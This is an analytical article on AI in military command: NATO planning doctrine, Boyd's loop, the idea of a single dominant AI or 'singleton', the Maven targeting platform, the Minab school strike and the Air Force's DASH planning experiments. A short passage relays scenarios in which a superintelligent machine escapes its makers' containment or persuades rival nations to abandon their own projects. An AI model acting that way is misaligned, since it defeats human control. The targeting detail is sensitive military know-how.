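# Human-machine teaming in military command and the prospect of a single dominant AI system

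## What are human-machine teams in command, and what would a single dominant AI be?

In human-machine teaming, people and artificial intelligence (AI) systems share the work of understanding a situation, planning and deciding. Armed forces use the phrase for many arrangements, including soldiers working alongside robots. In command, the human is a commander or staff officer and the machine is usually software.

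Definitions of a human-machine team differ in how much the machine must do. *Human-Machine Teaming 2030-2040* (Adams, Shuford and colleagues, 2023), a student project at the US Army War College, found no published definition from the US Department of Defense and used one from the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank: a relationship that consists of a human, a machine, and the interactions and dependencies between them. This is broad enough to include an officer with a pocket calculator. In *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations*, Maathuis and Cools (2025) require partners with complementary strengths who pursue shared goals and adjust their behaviour to each other. The looser definition has the advantage of covering software that does not learn from the officer.

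In *The Singleton Paradox*, the military theorist Ben Zweibelson (2023) links human-machine teaming to the "singleton", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defined as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Machines took over physical work and then some narrow kinds of thinking, and Zweibelson argues that one of them may eventually take over decision-making too, though he places this decades or even centuries away. Parts of the question are already practical, even without a machine more intelligent than people. A defence ministry that uses one system in all its headquarters has to decide who may overrule that system and what happens when its output is wrong, and the ministry's rivals have to guess what the system can do.

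### One decision on its way through a headquarters

The U.S. Air Force's *Command and Control* defines command as "the authority and responsibility to lead an organization to accomplish a mission". The agreed NATO definition of command and control, reproduced in NATO C2COE's *Mapping of C2* (2020), also begins with the authority of commanders, then covers their responsibilities and activities in directing forces. Software has this kind of authority only if someone grants it.

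The seven steps of NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Planning of Operations* (2026) show most clearly how a commander uses that authority. Suppose the alliance has to move heavy armoured forces by sea into a threatened country.

Planning starts with a directive from a higher authority. The staff gathers intelligence and reports, frames the problem and works out how much time it has. As a rule of thumb, it should use no more than a third of that time, because lower headquarters need the rest to make their own plans. Machines can first help at this stage, by working through the intelligence and reports.

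The next step is mission analysis, in which the staff turns information into an assessment. In NATO's example, the existing seaports can handle only limited traffic, so they cannot take large heavy forces quickly. Support troops must therefore go ahead to enlarge them, and the planners need an alternative in reserve. A program can supply the fact about the ports and might suggest the deductions that follow from it. The staff also proposes a list of the information that later decisions will depend on, which only the commander can approve.

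The staff then develops several courses of action, which are candidate plans to put before the commander. One might be to enlarge the port before the main force sails, and another to split the force between two smaller ports. According to Maathuis and Cools, AI-enabled systems now generate courses of action too.

The staff wargame each candidate plan move by move, working through friendly action, enemy reaction and counter-action, ideally against both the most likely enemy plan and the most dangerous one. NATO cautions that a wargame neither validates nor invalidates a plan, and says its real value is in letting the commander and staff visualise the operation. Wargames are tempting to automate because they take time and people. A simulation that ran ten thousand of them overnight would produce far more data, but it might leave the commander and staff with a poorer picture of the operation.

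The staff then compares the plans against criteria the commander has set, using the same weights for each plan, and recommends one. It may rate them in free text, single words, ranks or numbers. A machine can do the scoring, but the result depends on the weights, which reflect what the commander cares about, such as how much early arrival matters relative to losses at sea.

At the sixth step, the commander decides whether to accept a plan in full, accept one with changes, merge two or more, or order the staff to develop a new one. The staff then writes the detailed plan and sends out the orders. Under mission command, the commander states the intent and subordinates choose how to carry it out, so they still have many decisions to make.

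A decision-support system is software that analyses information and recommends options, which a person may accept or reject. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) write in *Stop Saying "AI"* that such systems have existed since the 1970s. Early ones relied on elaborate decision trees that people wrote by hand, while newer ones learn patterns from data. One of the paper's examples is MetaConstellation, made by the American company Palantir. It combines data from satellites, radars, acoustic detectors, ships' identification signals and social media, and its image models detect and track vehicles and structures. Palantir claims that the system also alerts users when events satisfy rules they have set.

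NATO planners already write rules of this sort. In one example from NATO doctrine, the staff recommends moving to a second supply base if the threat of ground attack has degraded the main base for more than two weeks and the second base is ready and guarded. A program could monitor those conditions continuously, but someone with the authority would still have to order the move.

### Boyd's cycle

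Military writers often shorten all this to the OODA loop, a cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting that the American colonel John Boyd introduced. Observing means taking in information, and orienting means making sense of it. On the popular reading, the side that completes the cycle faster leaves its opponent responding to a situation that has already changed. This is why decision advantage, the ability to decide and act effectively before the opponent can, is appealing. Wood and colleagues place decision-support systems in the first three stages, where the software sifts raw intelligence, builds a coherent picture of it, and then generates and ranks courses of action.

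Boyd was slow to draw the OODA loop. He spoke of "operating inside the OODA loop" by the mid-1970s, according to Slightly East of New's *Deep Dive into the OODA Loop*, a post on a website about his ideas, and in 1989 he still described four steps in a straight line. His sketch from June 1995 puts orientation at the centre, where heritage, culture, past experience and new information shape it. Slightly East of New's *The OODA Loop and Lean* notes that a line of "implicit guidance and control" runs directly from orientation to observation and to action.

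The two versions imply different roles for machines. If the four steps follow one another, software can speed up the first two and leave the third to a person. In the 1995 sketch, much of what people do follows from how they already understand the situation, without a separate moment of decision. Software that supplies that understanding would therefore influence their actions before anyone deliberately made a choice. The size of that influence in a real headquarters is an empirical question.

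### In the loop and on the loop

People are in the loop if they must approve each action, on the loop if they supervise and can intervene, and out of the loop if they do neither. Adams and colleagues give examples: the US Army's field artillery data system has a person in the loop, the Patriot air-defence system and the close-in weapon system have a person on the loop, and a fully autonomous lethal weapon would have nobody in either role. Defensive systems tend to move away from case-by-case approval because incoming missiles leave little time for it.

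The students expected command and control to move the same way, with people predominantly on the loop by 2040 and artificial agents replacing or assisting many staff officers. They called this "highly likely", which meant 71 to 85 per cent on their scale. They also said they were not experts in the subject, so their estimate is better evidence of what the Army was contemplating than of what will happen.

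These terms suit weapons better than headquarters, because whether to fire an air-defence battery is a single yes-or-no decision, while a plan contains hundreds of choices. A commander who signs a plan is in the loop for the plan as a whole but may never have looked at most of those choices.

The degree of involvement can also change during a task. Maathuis and Cools propose adjustable autonomy, and write an equation for how fast the authority delegated to the AI, U, rises or falls:

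dU/dt = k₁T + k₂S − k₃σ

Here T is the operator's trust in the AI, S is how far the two share one picture of the situation, and σ is how uncertain the surroundings are. In their invented case, a planning cell has an hour to judge whether a cyberattack on air defences in a coastal city would do disproportionate harm to civilians. They set the three constants at 0.45, 0.35 and 0.25 and begin with T at 0.40, S at 0.25 and σ at 0.35. These values give a rate of +0.18, so the machine's authority grows from the start. With S at its starting value, trust would have to fall to zero before the growth stopped, which is a weaker limit than the "strict governance" they describe. In the simulation, authority rose cautiously for about half an hour. Then trust collapsed faster than the oversight mechanism could gradually reduce the machine's autonomy, and authority dropped abruptly. No people took part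 and the starting values are assumptions, so the exercise tests the logic of a design but doesn't show how officers would behave.

### What "dominant" could mean

A shared platform is one AI system that serves many human commanders, who keep the authority to decide. The US military's Maven Smart System is the obvious current example. Such a platform controls much of what commanders see and possibly which options they see first. Any commander can overrule it within their own command, and the ministry that bought it can alter it or switch it off. It is dominant only in that all the commanders rely on it.

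A machine commander is an AI system that itself holds command authority over one state's forces. Its authority may be legal, or it may exist only in practice, where officers still sign the orders but nobody is able or willing to refuse one. It would control where forces go and what they attack. A government could formally overrule it, much as it can dismiss a general, but its ability to do so in practice would depend on whether enough people still knew how to run the forces without the machine. Other states would be outside the system's authority and could resist it.

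A singleton has a much wider scope than a human-machine team, and it need not be an AI. Bostrom says it can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and can exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and territory. A democratic world republic could be a singleton, as could a world dictatorship, a superintelligent machine or even a moral code that enforces itself everywhere. A world government would not be one if independent space colonies were within reach of Earth. No outside power could overrule a singleton, but its inhabitants might, since Bostrom allows that they or their elected representatives could set its goals. If it turned bad, however, there would be no better-run neighbour to overtake it, intervene, take in its emigrants or serve as an example to reformers.

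Zweibelson uses "singleton" for both the world authority and the defence AI of a single country, and at one point he pits one nation's singleton against another's. By Bostrom's definition, an authority with a rival of equal rank is not a singleton, so the countries in this scenario have machine commanders instead. Zweibelson also holds that there is no singleton wherever people with different judgements can change the direction of things, whereas Bostrom allows a singleton to contain an enormous variety of independent agents with their own goals, as in a liberal democracy.

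Evidence about a shared platform does not carry over to a machine commander, and evidence about a machine commander does not carry over to a singleton. Wood and colleagues similarly argue that a criticism of one type of military AI will not always apply to another. An experiment might show that officers plan better with a shared platform, but those officers would have been free to reject its output, and a machine commander takes that freedom away. The hope that a singleton would end arms races rests on its having no rivals, whereas a national machine commander would have rivals from the start.

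### Singularity, superintelligence and the nature of war

Zweibelson complains that people often confuse the singleton with the technological singularity. The singularity is an event in which machines become able to teach and improve themselves, and change accelerates beyond anything in earlier human experience. He traces the idea to the mathematician Vernor Vinge and its popularity to the futurist Ray Kurzweil. Superintelligence is a level of ability at which an intellect greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. A singleton is a distribution of power, and it doesn't require superintelligence. A world republic of ordinary people would be a singleton, while a superintelligent machine that advised a dozen governments without commanding anyone would not.

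Zweibelson grants that a superintelligent being is not automatically a singleton. But his scenarios rely on superintelligence at almost every step, because it lets the machine escape its makers' containment or persuade rival nations to give up their own projects. A less intelligent machine would need some other way to become dominant.

His boldest claim, that a singleton could transform or abolish war, depends on military theory's distinction between the nature and the character of war. The nature of war is what theorists believe all wars have in common, which for followers of the Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz includes the use of violence for political ends. The character of war is how people fight at a given time, with the weapons, organisations and ideas they have.

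## What AI do military commanders use now, and why?

The AI that commanders use today could at most change the character of war. Its advocates make a practical case for it, starting with the fact that armed forces collect more data than people can review. In Iraq and Afghanistan, American drones sometimes filmed around the clock without anyone reviewing the footage, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. The explainer also cites the technology chief of Maxar, a satellite company, who said in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's images.

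Gathering the data also took time. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran the Pentagon's Project Maven, has said that people spent about 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. This is one man's estimate about his own project, but if it is even roughly right, software that gathered the data would free a great deal of time for analysis.

The argument for speed is clearest with a moving target. If a missile launcher stays in one place for twenty minutes, a headquarters that needs two hours to identify it, find an aircraft and approve the strike will miss it, however good its analysts are, while one that needs ten minutes has a chance. Advocates apply this reasoning to whole wars, under the name "decision advantage", and worry that opponents are getting faster. The 2017 memo behind Project Maven, quoted in *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024),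 referred to keeping ahead of "increasingly capable adversaries and competitors". Growing capability is a reason for concern, but it isn't evidence that any opponent decides faster than American staffs do.

Advocates also promise smaller headquarters, which cost less and are easier to move and hide. To show how far staffs could shrink, they say that about 20 people have done the work of some 2,000.

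### From sensor feed to strike order

The Maven Smart System is the main American example of AI in command, and Palantir is its main builder. The software combines separate data feeds on a map that users work from on screen. At US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, Maven drew on 179 data sources in 2024, a figure CSIS takes from Katrina Manson's book on the project. The sources include satellite images, drone video, radar and intercepted signals. Vincent (2026), in *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*, also lists troop records and the state of supplies. Each user's role and security clearance determine what they can see, so allies can use the system without seeing every American secret.

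Image-recognition models then search the pictures for objects of military interest. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* describes a display in which yellow boxes mark possible targets and blue outlines mark friendly forces and no-strike zones. An analyst is supposed to check the labels. Maven identifies objects correctly only about 60 per cent of the time, according to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026), which attributes the figure to the Defense Department. Accuracy varies with conditions, because a tank in open desert is much easier to recognise than one under a camouflage net. Soldiers told Probasco's team that an algorithm had got worse when the weather changed, and operators sometimes switched algorithms off when they noticed accuracy falling.

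Once a user selects a target, the software ranks the available aircraft and other weapons by how soon each could strike, how far away it is and how much fuel it needs. Palantir calls this part the "AI Asset Tasking Recommender". Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that the same work used to involve "eight or nine systems", with people moving detections from one to another by hand.

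A person then makes the choice. In the version Probasco describes, the software sends a request up the chain of command, where someone must approve the strike. CSIS describes Pentagon demonstrations in which the user who picked the weapon can order the strike from the same screen and watch the result. These demonstrations show that the software leaves little work between seeing a target and attacking it. They don't prove that the chain of command has become shorter, because a demonstration may well leave out approvals that a real operation requires.

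These uses are narrower than the planning process in NATO doctrine. Maven helps most with choosing targets and the weapons to strike them with. Palantir also lists "AI-enabled deliberate planning and execution" among Maven's functions, but public accounts are mostly about targeting.

### From drone footage to the whole force

Project Maven began in April 2017, when Robert Work, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, set up a team to apply machine learning to drone footage. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took its place. Cukor wanted to connect intelligence with operations, and he found willing partners in the 18th Airborne Corps, an Army formation that deploys at short notice.

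The corps developed Maven into a targeting system through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, which progressed from simulations to live fire at practice targets. At least 21 companies took part. They worked in 90-day cycles, with engineers sitting beside the soldiers and changing the software in response to complaints. Early on, one soldier said bluntly that AI for artillery didn't work.

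In May 2024 the Pentagon gave Palantir a five-year contract to extend Maven to thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that run American operations in a region or field (Albon, 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). The contract was worth up to $480 million, and a year later the Pentagon raised that limit to nearly $1.3 billion.

Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg made the commitment long-term in a memo of 9 March 2026, which ordered that Maven become a programme of record, with its own line in the defence budget, by the end of the fiscal year in September. The memo also moved oversight from the agency that analyses satellite imagery to Stanley's office and made the Army responsible for future contracts. Feinberg wanted "AI-enabled decision-making as the cornerstone of our strategy", according to a Reuters report on the memo carried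 by Newsmax, *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026). The Pentagon has asked for $2.3 billion for Maven and a companion system for the 2027 fiscal year.

The number of Maven users has grown quickly, though the early figures are hard to reconcile. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, gave figures of about 50,000 for January 2026 and more than 100,000 for September. Palantir claims that the number has doubled every six months for more than two years. At that rate, the 20,000 users that CSIS gives for May 2025 would have grown to about 50,000 by January, which matches Mazol's figure. But Palantir's chief technology officer told Congress in 2024 that Maven already had "tens of thousands" of users, while the growth that Tom's Hardware reports implies only about 5,000 in March of that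 year. The sources may have been counting different things, since accounts are easy to hand out and some holders may rarely use them.

In September 2026 Stanley said that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" other systems for analysing data, according to *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026). The number is loose, and without the names of the old systems it is hard to tell whether the Pentagon has switched them off or some analysts have just stopped using them. Stanley also wants Maven to handle logistics, readiness and budget data, ExecutiveGov reports. His reason is that the Pentagon, in his view, is "really good" at tactical uses but not at tracing its supply chains well enough to prepare for a war that lasts 90 or 180 days.

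The Marine Corps opened Maven to all its commands, including the reserves, on 1 October 2026. Until then, only certain units had licences, and they could use the system only on the military's secret-level network. About 5,500 Marines used Maven in the month before an August summit on it, according to *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026). Marines now also file their situation reports through a Maven application. This affects how far commanders rely on the platform, because it now carries their subordinates' reports as well as sensor data.

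Almost all these signs of progress come from officials who run the programme or from the company that sells it. In April 2025, the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported on the Pentagon's wider effort to connect command and control across the services, in which Maven is now central. It found that the Pentagon lacked a framework to guide the work and had not tracked progress toward concrete goals.

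### Twenty people against two thousand

Advocates like to cite a comparison from Probasco's August 2024 study, published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. She writes that with Maven, roughly 20 people in the 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of the 2003 Iraq invasion's time-critical targeting cell, which had more than 2,000.

The study describes how the corps got the software built. It draws on interviews with soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, and on observation of one development exercise in June 2023. CSIS calls the study's performance comparison the "most striking publicly available measure" of Maven's gains, but the study gives no source or metric for it. "Performance" could mean targets per day, minutes per target or the share of correct choices.

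Probasco's figure of 2,000 also seems too high for the targeting cell, which Orban describes as a "25-person team" in *Time-sensitive targeting adds combat flexibility*, an Air Force article from the Iraq war. The cell worked inside an air operations centre that had 1,966 people on 21 March 2003, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2003), a statistical summary of the air campaign. Probasco probably means the whole centre, though she doesn't say so.

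That centre also ran an air campaign of more than 41,000 sorties in 30 days and managed the airspace for all of them. Over the same period, coalition forces carried out 156 missions against time-sensitive targets (leaders, terrorists and weapons of mass destruction) and another 686 against other mobile or important targets, or about 28 missions a day in total. The cell had software that put maps, satellite photographs and lists of available aircraft on one officer's screen. One of its officers said the cell had got support to special forces within two or three minutes.

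The two cells differ by only five people, 20 against 25. That comparison understates the saving, because the 25 relied on the rest of the centre for planning and approval and may have been only one shift. The 20 also had help from outside their cell, including from the company engineers. A proper test would give both teams the same targets, count everyone who contributed and record the mistakes. Without such a test, there is very little evidence that Maven shrinks a headquarters a hundredfold. A smaller saving is plausible, since the software takes over work that people used to do by hand.

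Army leaders hope that firing units will make a thousand "high-quality decisions" an hour about which targets to choose and which to dismiss. Tom's Hardware reports that the head of the imagery agency said Maven can already generate a thousand targeting recommendations an hour. Judging those recommendations is a separate task. If 20 people divided a thousand decisions an hour equally, each person would have 72 seconds per target.

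### The war with Iran

The attack on Iran that the United States and Israel began on 28 February 2026 became the largest public test of Maven so far. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Officials say the forces used Maven to identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours, and Stanley credits it with helping them strike 13,000 in 38 days, an average of about 340 a day.

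It is hard to say how much Maven contributed to these large totals. CSIS describes the first day as a tenfold increase on what was possible before, but gives no baseline. As a rough comparison, the Air Force counted nearly 20,000 aim points hit by coalition aircraft over 30 days in Iraq in 2003, or about 660 a day. The two wars aren't directly comparable, because most of the 2003 strikes supported ground troops or hit whatever pilots found in assigned areas, and one target can have several aim points. Still, American forces could hit hundreds of aim points a day long before Maven. The number of targets they hit also depends on how many aircraft and missiles they have, and a strike total doesn't show how many strikes hit the right target.

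On the first day, an American strike hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Military Times reported that UN and Iranian officials counted at least 168 dead, including more than 100 children under 12. Other counts differ somewhat. The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval installation of Iran's Revolutionary Guard and had been inside its perimeter until a wall went up between 2013 and 2016.

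Bloomberg has the fullest account of what went wrong, based on officials who know of an unpublished Pentagon inquiry. According to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, which relates Bloomberg's account, the main targeting database still listed the site as military. An analyst had reportedly noticed some of the changes there in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to that database. Advocates expect data fusion to close gaps like this. But Maven could put 179 sources on one map and still pass on an old error if the correction was in a source that nobody had connected.

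Some Central Command staff also expected Maven to warn them about dated or inconsistent intelligence, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, which draws on the same Bloomberg report. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there is no evidence its software was to blame. After the strike came to light, the company built tools that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, which suggests that staff had been relying on a check Maven did not yet make.

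The officials also blamed the order for an overwhelming opening assault, which left less time to review targets, and the Pentagon's cuts to the staff who work on protecting civilians. Either could have led to the same mistake with older software. Former officers have blamed people rather than AI because people supplied the stale data, but part of the problem was what those people believed the software would do for them.

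Nothing public shows that an AI system decided on its own to attack the school. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, has said people keep the final authority over what to strike and when. By 23 October 2026, the Pentagon had not published its inquiry, and the AI's exact role was unresolved, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). A UN-backed fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime by launching indiscriminate attacks, including the one on the school.

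### Language models inside Maven

Maven's image models find objects. Palantir has added large language models that work with text, and officers can ask them questions in ordinary language. A former Maven technology chief told Manson that these models help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions, develop courses of action and find patterns across thousands of detections. Palantir's documents also describe assistants that answer questions about uploaded files, and a tool that helps staff apply the rules for sharing intelligence with allies.

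So far the language model has been Claude, made by Anthropic, which Palantir brought to classified networks under a partnership announced in November 2024. Military Times reports that Claude ranks targets by strategic importance and drafts a legal justification for each strike. If so, it is being used for part of the judgement as well as the paperwork, and a ready-made legal argument may be harder to question than one staff have to write themselves. It is much less clear how well Claude does either job. In Manson's book, an anonymous official says that language models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition, but CSIS gives no measurement to support the claim.

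The Pentagon has since ordered its suppliers to remove Claude, in a dispute with Anthropic over limits on how Claude can be used. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX have agreements to provide models on classified networks, though CSIS could not establish which of these models, if any, Maven would use.

Staff also have GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's central portal for AI tools. It offers Google's Gemini and, more recently, models from OpenAI and xAI. Stanley's office is moving its tool for searching defence policy there. The portal is for general work and does not issue orders, but it makes language models available to staff who have nothing to do with targeting.

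### NATO, Poland and the question of who decides

NATO bought its own version of Maven, MSS NATO, in March 2025. According to the encyclopaedia article *Project Maven*, NATO bought it for Allied Command Operations, which runs the alliance's military operations, and planned to start using it within 30 days. Few details are public about how NATO uses the system. More is known about Ukraine, where forces use Maven and other Palantir software to help intercept Russian attack drones, according to Defence24's *Polish Armed Forces and artificial intelligence. MoD signs an agreement with Palantir*.

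Poland is the newest Maven customer. Adamowski (2026), in *Poland picks Palantir’s Maven to power military decision-making with AI*, reported the contract on 30 November. The five-year contract costs about $300 million and covers every branch of the Polish forces, according to TechRadar's *Palantir signs another major government defense deal*. The defence minister says only Poland will hold the servers, encryption keys and data. The government has not published the contract, so outsiders cannot verify those guarantees, as Clubic's *Alors que l'Europe cherche des alternatives souveraines, la Pologne mise sur Palantir* points out.

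Warsaw also says that authorised commanders will make the decisions and Maven will offer them possible courses of action, according to Fakti.bg's *Poland signs $300 million deal with Palantir*. Palantir likewise says that people select and approve the targets in the American system. Maven is therefore a shared platform on which a person formally has to approve each strike. These assurances come from the buyers and the seller, and they cover only who has the authority to refuse a recommendation. It is harder to establish how often anyone refuses one.

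## Do human-machine teams plan better than people alone?

Software can now draft military plans far faster than officers can, and in one US Air Force experiment the best tool's plans were also twice as likely to be workable. It is harder to tell whether officers plan better with such a tool, because most of the scores the Air Force has released are for the software working alone.

In 2025, the Air Force held three experiments called DASH, short for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, at an unclassified site in Las Vegas. In each, programmers from the Air Force and several companies spent up to two weeks building tools for battle managers, who direct aircraft during an operation and find weapons for the targets that come up. According to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, the Air Force has divided command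 and control into 52 decisions, and each sprint focused on one part of that scheme.

### The three experiments of 2025

In DASH 1, held in April, battle managers had to work out which actions they could take within the rules of engagement, such as striking, rescuing or resupplying something on the battlefield. Four companies and an Air Force team wrote software for the task. American and Canadian battle managers worked through a combat scenario with their usual tools, then a similar one with the new software. The Air Force's own account, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), reports that the average decision time fell to about a seventh when people worked with the software. The software responded to more than twice as many problems as people alone and produced three times as many valid solutions, with a similar error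 rate.

For DASH 2, in July, six companies and an Air Force team built software that picks the best available weapon for a target, with choices including aircraft, Army missile-defence batteries and Navy destroyers. The final demonstrations compared battle managers who used the tools with battle managers who did not. Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* reports that the software made recommendations in under ten seconds, generated 30 times more options than the human-only teams and was about as accurate as people. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem.

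British operators joined the Americans and Canadians in September for DASH 3, which again included six companies and an Air Force team. This time the task was to draft whole courses of action for problems such as planning an airstrike, rerouting aircraft whose base was damaged, or protecting a disabled Navy vessel. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the software took less than a minute and that 97 per cent of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid. People typically took around 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of their plans met the same standard.

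### Fast plans with subtle mistakes

The official account of DASH 2 makes the software sound more reliable than Major General Robert Claude did when he spoke to reporters that September. He said that it had drafted ten courses of action in roughly eight seconds, while people took about 16 minutes to draft three. But the machine's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable", according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* includes Claude's example that the software might choose a weapon with an infrared sensor even though the sky was cloudy. An officer has to know how the weapon works and what the weather is like to catch that mistake.

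Both accounts could be right if people were also making many mistakes. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, told DefenseScoop that about 70 per cent of one company's recommendations were valid and that software and people had similar error rates. If that company was typical, roughly three in ten human choices were wrong as well. Ohlund added that a single fix to the algorithm would have raised the valid share above 90 per cent, but this is an estimate rather than a test result.

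The speed figures are hard to reconcile. By Claude's numbers, the software was 120 times faster at producing a batch of plans, or 400 times faster per plan. Ohlund said it was sixteen times faster, which would mean that people took about two minutes if the software took eight seconds. One battle manager said the unaided process took about ten minutes. These sources may have been timing different things.

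By any of these measures, checking plans becomes the slow part of the job instead of drafting them. An officer who spent two minutes on each of the ten machine plans would need 20 minutes, which is longer than people took to write three plans of their own. The tools rank their suggestions, so an officer could check only the top few, but the Air Force has given no separate figure for how often those are sound.

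### What lies behind the 97 per cent

Ohlund himself pointed out several weaknesses in the DASH 3 comparison, which Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* describes. The 97 per cent figure is the best tool's score, while 48 per cent is what people typically managed. A fairer test would compare the best tool with the best crew, or the average tool with the average crew. The official article omits the other tools' scores, the number of plans behind each percentage and the criteria for a "viable" plan. If there were few plans, the top score could be partly luck.

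The test was also hard for the human participants. The organisers deliberately gave them problems outside their normal training, set a one-hour limit and kept them under pressure. Most participants had experience of air operations, but the problems also involved ships, space systems and electronic warfare. One was an enlisted airman with two years' training who had never worked with electronic warfare. The crews couldn't use their usual classified networks and data, so they had to learn substitutes as well as about 20 pages of briefing documents. Many forgot or misremembered the details when making decisions. A score of 48 per cent under these conditions is a poor guide to how well the same people plan a familiar operation.

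Testing them this way is reasonable because a battle manager in a major war might well have to call on a Navy destroyer or a satellite. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger said after DASH 2 that he didn't have the training to make full use of other services' systems. Software that covers every weapon on the list would help him most with the systems he knows least, but he is also least able to recognise a bad recommendation about those systems.

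The company behind the 97 per cent tool had put all the data into a consistent form, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance for its algorithm. The figure of "under a minute" evidently doesn't include this work. In a real headquarters, somebody would have to do it with reports that keep arriving and may contradict each other.

The simulation also couldn't fully represent weather, so people announced its effects by hand, for instance by declaring an airfield closed or a flight delayed. A tool can plan around a closed airfield without knowing how cloud affects an infrared sensor. Claude had described that kind of sensor error two months after DASH 2, and we can't tell from the DASH 3 result whether the developers had fixed it. Ohlund's team did report seeing no hallucinations, meaning invented or irrelevant output. Limiting the tools to a fixed set of data that people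 had already verified probably helped.

Drafting courses of action is only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's process for producing an executable plan. If each step took people 19 minutes, the whole process would take a little over four hours, and a tool that cut one step to a minute would save about 7 per cent of that time. Developers could write software for the other 12 steps too, but Ohlund said that none of the DASH 3 tools was ready for operational use, even for the step it was designed to do.

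Even so, a gap of 49 percentage points is large, and people and software received the same briefing. This is decent evidence that well-prepared software can draft better plans for unfamiliar problems than overloaded people can. It is much weaker evidence about ordinary staff work, where officers know their equipment and the data is messier.

### Measuring the team

The clearest measurement of a team in the DASH series is the seven-fold cut in decision time in DASH 1. But the battle managers always did the run without software first, so some of the improvement may have come from having practised on a similar scenario. The Air Force could have separated the two effects by having half the crews start with the software.

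The other DASH 1 results measure the software's output, though they are easy to mistake for team results. Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* reported that the tools doubled the number of problems that people could address. According to the official release, the software responded to twice as many. Software can produce answers to twice as many problems even if the officers using it don't have time to read them.

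For DASH 2, the Air Force collected data on operators' performance, their workload and how they worked with the tools, but the figures it released cover the software's speed, output and accuracy. The published comparison from DASH 3 is also between machine plans and human plans. The closest evidence on teams is a remark by Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, a participant, who said that some of the software's drafts were "about 80% solutions" and made a good starting point. The most useful numbers from the experiment would be how long her crew needed to finish those drafts and how good the finished plans were.

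In May 2026 the Air Force linked tools from the first three sprints in an experiment called MASH. One program proposed what to do about a target, a second matched weapons to that action, and a third added the supporting aircraft and other forces. Henley reports in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* that, according to Captain Adam Sochia, his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one assignment a week earlier and could now complete five or six in that time. The claimed improvement in the team's performance is impressive, but it comes from one officer, and his crew had also had a week to practise.

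MASH made accuracy more important because each program built on the output of the one before. If three linked programs were each right nine times in ten, and their errors were independent, the final plan would be right about 73 per cent of the time unless someone caught the mistakes. The Air Force has released no accuracy figures. When DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* appeared, Ohlund said the analysis was still under way and early trends resembled the previous results.

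The Air Force held another DASH in July 2026. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* describes baseline runs followed by runs with the companies' tools, with Air Force software measuring performance. That is the right comparison, but the article gives no numbers. Elizabeth Frost, who led the experiment for the Air Force Research Laboratory, said that a well-designed team can free up an operator's mental resources. A lighter workload would be useful, but it doesn't guarantee a better plan.

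### People with AI in other fields

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from outside the armed forces that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to beat both when the people were better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Combinations also did worse at tasks that involved making a decision than at tasks that involved creating something.

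If DASH 3 followed this pattern, a crew given the best tool would improve on the crew's 48 per cent but might not match the tool's 97. Officers would correct some of the tool's mistakes but also spoil some of its good plans. Planning involves both creating and deciding, so the software may help a staff more by drafting a plan than by recommending which one to choose.

Wrongly rejecting an AI's suggestion matters less in planning than in many of these experiments. A person who overrules a correct AI when labeling a single image always gets the answer wrong, but a commander with ten candidate plans needs only one that works. Rejecting a good plan does little harm if another good one is left, so accepting a bad plan is the more serious mistake. The experiments also date from 2020 to mid-2023, so they involved older AI systems than officers use now.

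The meta-analysis is still evidence against the common assumption that adding a person to a good system must improve its output. An armed force may want an officer to approve every plan because someone has to answer for it. If it also wants better plans, it should have officers make the judgements they make better than the software does, such as whether a plan fits the commander's aim.

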